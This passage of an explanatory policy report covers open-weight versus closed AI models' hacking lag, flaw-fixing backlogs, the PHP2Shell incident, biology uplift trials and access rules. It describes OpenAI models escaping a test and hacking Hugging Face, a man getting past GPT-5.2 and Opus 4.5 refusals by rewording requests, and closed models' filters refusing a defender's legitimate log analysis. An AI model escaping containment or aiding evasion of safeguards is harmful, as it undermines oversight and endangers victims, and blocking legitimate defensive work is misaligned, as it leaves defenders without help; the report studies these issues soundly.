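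The models then attacked a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. This range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the leading closed models at hacking. The estimated gap of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

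Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though most would probably stall at the same early steps.

The real lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. The range also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looked more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. This matters less for the lag, since open and closed models had the same advantage. AISI also had fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and it could not tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long job.

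Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months since January. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the British tests showed the gap in hacking narrowing. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they can see, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar problems.

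### The Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model between those dates. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best US models managed this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

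On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). If one success is enough to count as catching up, an open-weight developer did so in under four months, though Kimi K3 had not caught up at all in producing an exploit that takes over a browser.

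In October, Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed data about hacking from the model's training but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. The precautions doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

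Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot had published the weights. On three new cyber ranges with stronger security, it did about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that has antivirus software on every machine and blocks weaker ways of logging in, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The testers turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi did not refuse any requests.

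*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The result is still strong evidence that a model anyone can download can now do things that only restricted models could do in the spring.

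| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 to 5 months |

Moonshot's precautions did not keep K3.1 Pro behind Mythos 5, but the company had said only that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Two OpenAI models had already completed Zero Energy, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier on these tests. A developer can meet this aim and still give everyone the abilities that the best closed models had a few months earlier.

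The British tests may also understate what attackers could do with K3.1 Pro. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training, rather than by how it behaves on release. Such a group could try to restore what Moonshot left out, and the unfiltered version's score gives a rough idea of how much capability there is to recover.

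### Testing Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That forecast has held up fairly well. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about five months later, slightly before the predicted period began. The warning that companies might release such models without effective safeguards also proved right.

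But Anthropic predicted "many" companies, and the Kimi result adds only one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview before Anthropic made the forecast. It's also unclear whether K3.1 Pro is in the same class in every respect. The December comparison covers attacks on whole networks, but in July Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in writing exploits.

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, cybersecurity executive Alex Stamos similarly estimated in April that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, open-weight models took about seven. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now expects them to match today's best closed models in 2027. A simple check is whether an open-weight model completes Zero Energy in the first half of 2027, as one should if the lag stays at four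 to seven months.

### How a capability spreads

These lags show roughly when everyone can get a capability, but a particular attacker may get it sooner. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the time a sophisticated group needs to find an adequate substitute by any route as a separate quantity that cannot be inferred from release dates.

The fastest substitute for Mythos Preview was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI developed independently. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Early comparisons made the two models look closer than they were because both scored near the maximum on several tests, even though Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private, so its development did not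 by itself give attackers an unrestricted model, but one more company now had to guard a model with these capabilities and decide who could use it.

Publishing a model's weights ends the restriction on its capabilities for everyone at once. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro eleven days after introducing each model. That was just long enough for the British and American institutes to report on K3 before its release, though neither could have stopped it. The results for K3.1 Pro came out in December, when anyone could already download the model.

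Theft can give one group the exact model instead of an approximation. Measurements of the lag may miss it, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Unauthorised accounts can also give a few people early access. A small group of outsiders had access to Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Unlike a stolen copy, this access ends when the company closes the account.

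Developers can also copy a capability by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation transfers selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs a lot of computing power.

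A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, if most of the copied answers were about other subjects.

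If this is right, filters that block answers about hacking also keep hacking skills out of copies. But this protection may not last, because a copy that is good enough at programming may not need many examples of attacks to learn hacking. K3.1 Pro did well on the new ranges even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements.

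Attackers can also get more out of a weaker model without copying anything. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to do this:

- Letting a model use more computing power on each problem helps it catch up. One version of DeepSeek's model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
- Software around the model can supply tools and divide up the work. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
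- Special data can add skills that the model's developer never tested for. A government might, for example, have a private collection of undisclosed flaws.

Once someone has designed good software for running a model, the design spreads freely. Defenders can use it too, and it improves closed models as well as open ones, so the gap between them may not shrink. But attackers will reach any fixed level of skill sooner, such as the ability to break into a typical hospital's network. A model that couldn't do this when it was published may be able to six months later, with the same weights but better tools.

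### What could lengthen the lag

The United States is trying to slow Chinese developers by limiting their use of advanced chips. Earlier rules covered chip sales, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. In July, Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported the US government's claim that Moonshot had both bought advanced Nvidia systems and rented computing time abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for large amounts of such computing power in overseas data centres. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical exports.

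*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and, according to unnamed people familiar with its plans, thinks the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.AI had wanted to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release has been delayed. One source blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

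Doubling the interval between open-weight releases would lengthen the average lag behind closed models, but not double it. Suppose that closed models improve steadily, that Moonshot is the only company publishing strong open-weight models, and that each of its releases matches the closed models of 5 months earlier. With a release every 6 months, the wait for an open equivalent of a new closed model ranges from 5 to almost 11 months and averages 8. The wait is longest when the closed model comes out slightly too late for one release to match it. With a release every 12 months, the wait ranges from 5 to almost 17 months and averages 11, so defenders gain 3 months on average.

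The gain would be larger if a shortage of chips also made each release weaker, and smaller if other developers filled the gaps. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 the same week the reports about GLM-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. Such improvements reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

The controls seem to be having an effect. Before the new rule, Nvidia had already limited how much capacity its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports black-market prices of up to $2.8 million for a rack of advanced chips. High prices mean chips are scarce, but also that some smugglers still have them to sell. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think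 the restrictions will work in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

China itself could lengthen the lag. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If officials applied the proposed rules to the weights of general-purpose models, the rules might do more than the American chip rule, because they would restrict releases directly. If officials applied them only to specialised hacking tools, a model like K3.1 Pro would probably remain legal to publish.

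### Do hacking lags apply to biology?

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. The little evidence on biology suggests that the lag may be shorter there. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology and ability to troubleshoot experiments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. In hacking, the lag at that time was six to ten months.

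The test may have been too easy to separate the models, since the best ones scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had the same problem. A written test also leaves out laboratory work. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous pathogen.

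Copying may also be harder to prevent in biology, where Anthropic's defence against distillation had only mixed results. A government planning its vaccine stockpiles should therefore not count on having even four months between the first closed model with dangerous biological knowledge and the first open-weight one.

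## Whether defenders can keep up once attackers have the tools

Once attackers have a model as good as the defenders', the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology, which is called the offence-defence balance. The balance may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it can change as the technology improves.

In software, defenders have an advantage because they can remove a flaw for good. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding flaws may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose attackers and defenders search independently, and each has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they alone found, a share p(1 − p) of the total. If defenders fix only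 a fraction f of what they find, the share rises to p(1 − fp).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% | 80% |

Attackers do no better with very good tools than with poor ones if defenders fix every flaw they find. If defenders fix only one in eight, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. If both sides used the same model and found exactly the same flaws, attackers would get nothing when defenders fix them all, but the last column would hardly change.

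Biology has no equivalent of fixing the last flaw in a piece of software, because a vaccine protects against one disease and perhaps its close relatives, and an attacker can choose another. But biological attackers have to do slow physical work. A hacker whose exploit fails can try again in seconds, while someone whose experiment fails may lose weeks and not know why. AI helps hackers mainly by making attacks faster and more numerous, whereas it would help biological attackers mainly by supplying skill. They would still need materials that defenders can try to keep from them.

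### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Someone has to reproduce a newly found flaw to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The finder then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a fix that every user has to install. Anthropic explains that, by convention, finders publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw.

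Finding software flaws has become much easier. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By late May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, based on a survey of only some of the partners.

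Anthropic's updates do not give the total number of these flaws that partners have fixed. Some partners have moved fast. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Customers using a public Anthropic model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Companies like these own the code and employ people who can change it.

The best public record covers open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scans such projects and keeps a dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

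| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models report a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checks it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, or fewer than 2 percent of everything the models had flagged. By May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported, about 14 percent. Anthropic gave three explanations at the time: most of the reports were recent, some fixes appear without announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation was weaker by November.

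Much of the delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. About 28,000 possible flaws were still waiting for an outside check or a report. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers asked for the raw findings, but this leaves the checking to maintainers. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the many flaws still unpatched.

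*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September. Maintainers have therefore released about 26 fixes a week since then. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports are duplicates and maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix others.

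The number of fixes is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, 15 of them from the previous two months. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took its figures from a public ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Anthropic's separate dashboard added 208 fixes over the same two months, so the ledger probably lags behind. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Outsiders cannot check most of the findings while they remain secret, although publishing them early would help attackers.

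The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still undecided. VulnCheck says attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence against the alarm over Mythos. However, successful early repair would also keep that number low, and the count excludes every flaw that is still secret.

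AI can also write many of the fixes, and Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use it for this. But AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so a person still has to review them. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security in August. Part of it is for designs that rule out whole classes of attack, which would save maintainers from repairing similar flaws one by one. The credits pay for using AI models, but the scarcest resource is people who know the code well enough to approve a change.

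A released fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations take months. The fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, so users have less time to install each fix.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two related flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the repair took so long.

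A PHP developer had noticed the first signs in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. If a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could corrupt its own memory. Nobody could show how an attacker would use this. The security team worked on several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

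Researchers using AI ended the argument over whether a weakness in PHP was dangerous. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, separately reported that it was exploitable. Calif's report showed that an attacker could take over a server. Two weeks later, the security company Wiz found another line of attack. PHP's developers already knew about the weakness, so the researchers' most useful contribution was proof that it was dangerous. The developers made the repair their top priority, and it took 71 days, including nights and weekends.

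The same surge in AI-assisted research also hindered the PHP security team, which since July had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. An outsider with an AI model needs very little time to produce a false report, but checking it can take an expert hours.

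The developers had planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' official identifiers began circulating online, and the team rushed the fixes out the next day. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, so someone had either found the flaw independently or heard about it before the public leak. Widespread attempts began soon after the fixes came out.

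Website operators then had to act within hours, and many were not ready. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers ran outdated versions. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. This protected the sites from attack but cut off their users.

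The known damage so far is limited. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell, but not widely. Soon afterwards, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described attacks in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Spies who break in quietly may go unnoticed for months, so the number of victims could be higher.

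The ten weeks of secrecy were valuable because a fix existed by the time most attackers learned of the flaws. Ten weeks was enough only because the team was by then working around the clock. Far more time was lost between 2024 and August 2026, when PHP's developers knew of a possible problem but did not settle on a repair because they had too few people and no good way of making decisions. A better model for finding flaws would not have helped with the staffing or the decision-making. More money for maintainers would have helped, and the PHP team has also begun to allow decisions by majority.

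### More attacks with familiar methods

On 24 November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

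The rise may be steep, judging by figures from Japan. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. Counts like this can also exaggerate a rise, because a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

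A case from earlier in the year shows how little skill an attacker now needs. Uren describes a young man who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server he was using for the attacks, where investigators later found it. His instructions were often vague, but the models worked out which services were exposed, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He claimed to be doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

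Many organisations lack ordinary precautions, even though these might stop most such attacks. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, only 40 percent of businesses said they used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. About a third had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Through its Cyber Essentials scheme, the government also certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of protection, and it says that those with these protections make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too, so the protections may explain only part of the difference.

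Defenders may fall behind partly because attacks used to be too rare for many firms to justify spending much on security. Suppose a small firm has a 0.5 percent chance each year of an attack that costs it £1 million. Its expected loss is only £5,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend £20,000 a year on prevention. If attacks become eight times as common, the expected loss rises to £40,000 and the same spending pays for itself. More attacks should persuade more firms to protect themselves, but a firm may not notice the change until after a break-in, and thousands of firms cannot all hire security staff at once.

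Another reason, which PHP2Shell exposed, is that organisations often do not know what software they run. Making an inventory is dull and brings no visible benefit until an emergency. Old systems are also hard to fix. A hospital may depend on a program that works only with an outdated version of PHP, and it then has to replace that program before it can install the fix, which can take a year and require a budget that nobody has approved. AI could make the inventory and rewrite old programs, which may be as useful to defenders as finding more flaws.

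Telling every organisation to become more resilient can also be unfair. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, note the objection that calls for resilience make new risks seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people exposed to them. They propose judging companies that deploy AI agents partly by how well their products help others notice failures and recover. The same principle applies to software in general. A manufacturer that turns on automatic updates and two-factor authentication by default can protect thousands of customers who would never have turned them on themselves.

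### How much AI helps a novice in biology

Biological attacks are too rare to show how much AI helps attackers, so researchers have to estimate this from controlled trials. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Expert graders gave an average score of 25 percent to people who had only the internet and 63 percent to people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protection, so it released Opus 4 with extra safeguards.

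*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found an even bigger effect on written work. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert results. Almost 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

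Laboratory work gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 novices try a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. This is about four people against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.6 times.

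The trials suggest that AI models of 2025 gave novices much of the knowledge they lacked and little of the practical laboratory skill, which was still a real barrier. But the laboratory trial is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. People may also get more out of the same models as they gain experience, because Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. And a determined group could work for years, while the volunteers had one summer. Governments should repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models, because it measures the most important barrier and the 2025 result will not stay valid for long.

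### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, planned for the possibility that this barrier will eventually fall. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), written before the release of ChatGPT, he warned that thousands of people might gain the ability to start a pandemic. He proposed that governments delay the spread of that ability, detect any new outbreak early, and defend people in ways that work against any pathogen. The first measure is a limited fortress, and the other two are distributed defence.

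To delay attackers, Esvelt wants a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, since anyone could learn from the published results which viruses to make. He would also require laboratories to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents and every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

Tests have shown serious gaps in this screening. In a 2024 exercise, Esvelt and colleagues ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, harmless on their own, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins on a computer, without making them, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work.

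The *Science* study is the more encouraging of the two, because the researchers warned the software makers first and suppliers got the fix before publication, much as happens with software flaws. But an update helps only where suppliers use the screening software and act on its warnings. Many countries have no law requiring this, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. Screening will probably stop careless or unskilled attackers, but it would have to cover every supplier and every machine to stop a patient one.

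Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found one week earlier will have infected about a fifth as many people, and one found three weeks earlier less than a hundredth as many. Most disease tests look for a pathogen that doctors already suspect. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and in samples from travellers, and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a virus that nobody has seen before, or one that spreads for months before it makes people ill. An American programme showed the value of testing air travellers when it found one subvariant of Omicron 43 days before anyone else reported it in the United States, although it was looking for a known virus.

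Vaccines usually arrive too late to stop the first wave. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. A modelling study in *The Lancet Global Health* (2024) estimated that meeting that goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19. Even 100 days may be too slow. US blood surveys found that the share of Americans who had ever had COVID-19 rose from about 34 percent in December 2021 to 58 percent in February 2022, as Omicron spread. An attacker could make a virus spread even faster by releasing it in several cities at once.

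Society therefore has to slow an outbreak until the vaccine is ready. If 100 people are infected and cases double every three days, the virus would run out of people to infect well before day 100. If precautions lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200 new cases by day 100 for every 100 at the start. Many more people could then avoid exposure until a vaccine is ready.

Esvelt's main priorities are protective equipment and clean air. He wants comfortable, reusable respirators for everyone who keeps power, water, food and health care running, so that they can keep working while other people stay at home. He also wants buildings to install lamps that kill airborne germs with a kind of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for people. Both would work against any airborne virus, including one designed to resist existing vaccines, which makes them biology's closest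 equivalent to a software fix that removes a whole class of flaws. But manufacturers would need years to supply this equipment, so it will help only if governments buy it before an attack. Some recent policy has cut preparation instead, as when the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, in August 2025 on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

Nobody knows how well such a plan would work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same gap for most resilience measures. In cybersecurity, attackers test the defences every day, and investigators can see afterwards which precautions failed. A biological attack might come once in decades, or never. If one did come, it would be too late to discover that the respirators fit badly or that a health agency could not read the warning in the sewage data. Governments can test some of this now by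 placing harmless orders with DNA suppliers, adding a harmless genetic marker to sewage without telling the laboratory, and timing the delivery of respirators to every worker at a power station.

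## Who is let in and who decides

A fortress has drawbacks even if no attacker gets in. Its filters and access rules also shut out some people defending against attacks, and whoever sets the rules gains power over everyone who needs the model.

### A defender locked out

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff needed to work out quickly what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first gave the log to leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports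 that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The staff switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves, so the credentials in the log never left the company. It took them hours instead of days to work out the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity was only a decoy. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused.

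Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an incident. David Sacks, a White House adviser, drew the broader conclusion that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is persuasive for reading a log, which GLM-5.2 did well, but less so for writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was still far behind the best US models that month.

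Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 percent of the malicious requests and 5 percent of the rest. The filter then blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one it blocks. Widening the margin can stop at most the remaining 1 percent of malicious requests, but it can block many more legitimate ones.

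The usual response is verified access, which checks who is asking because the text of a request doesn't show this. After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to The Record. But defenders need approval in advance. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Anthropic now aims to answer within two days even for the simplest level of access, so a company that applied on discovering a similar break-in could spend half the attack waiting. Approval also has to cover the model the defender needs. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that Anthropic's programme at the time covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5.

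In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues for verified access but concedes that intruders can steal an approved user's credentials and that insiders can misuse a model. An AI company therefore still has to monitor the users it has approved, which some defenders will dislike because it means handing over records of their weaknesses. Ondrejka is the chief technology officer of a firm that sells AI software to the military and acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules.

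### The government steps in

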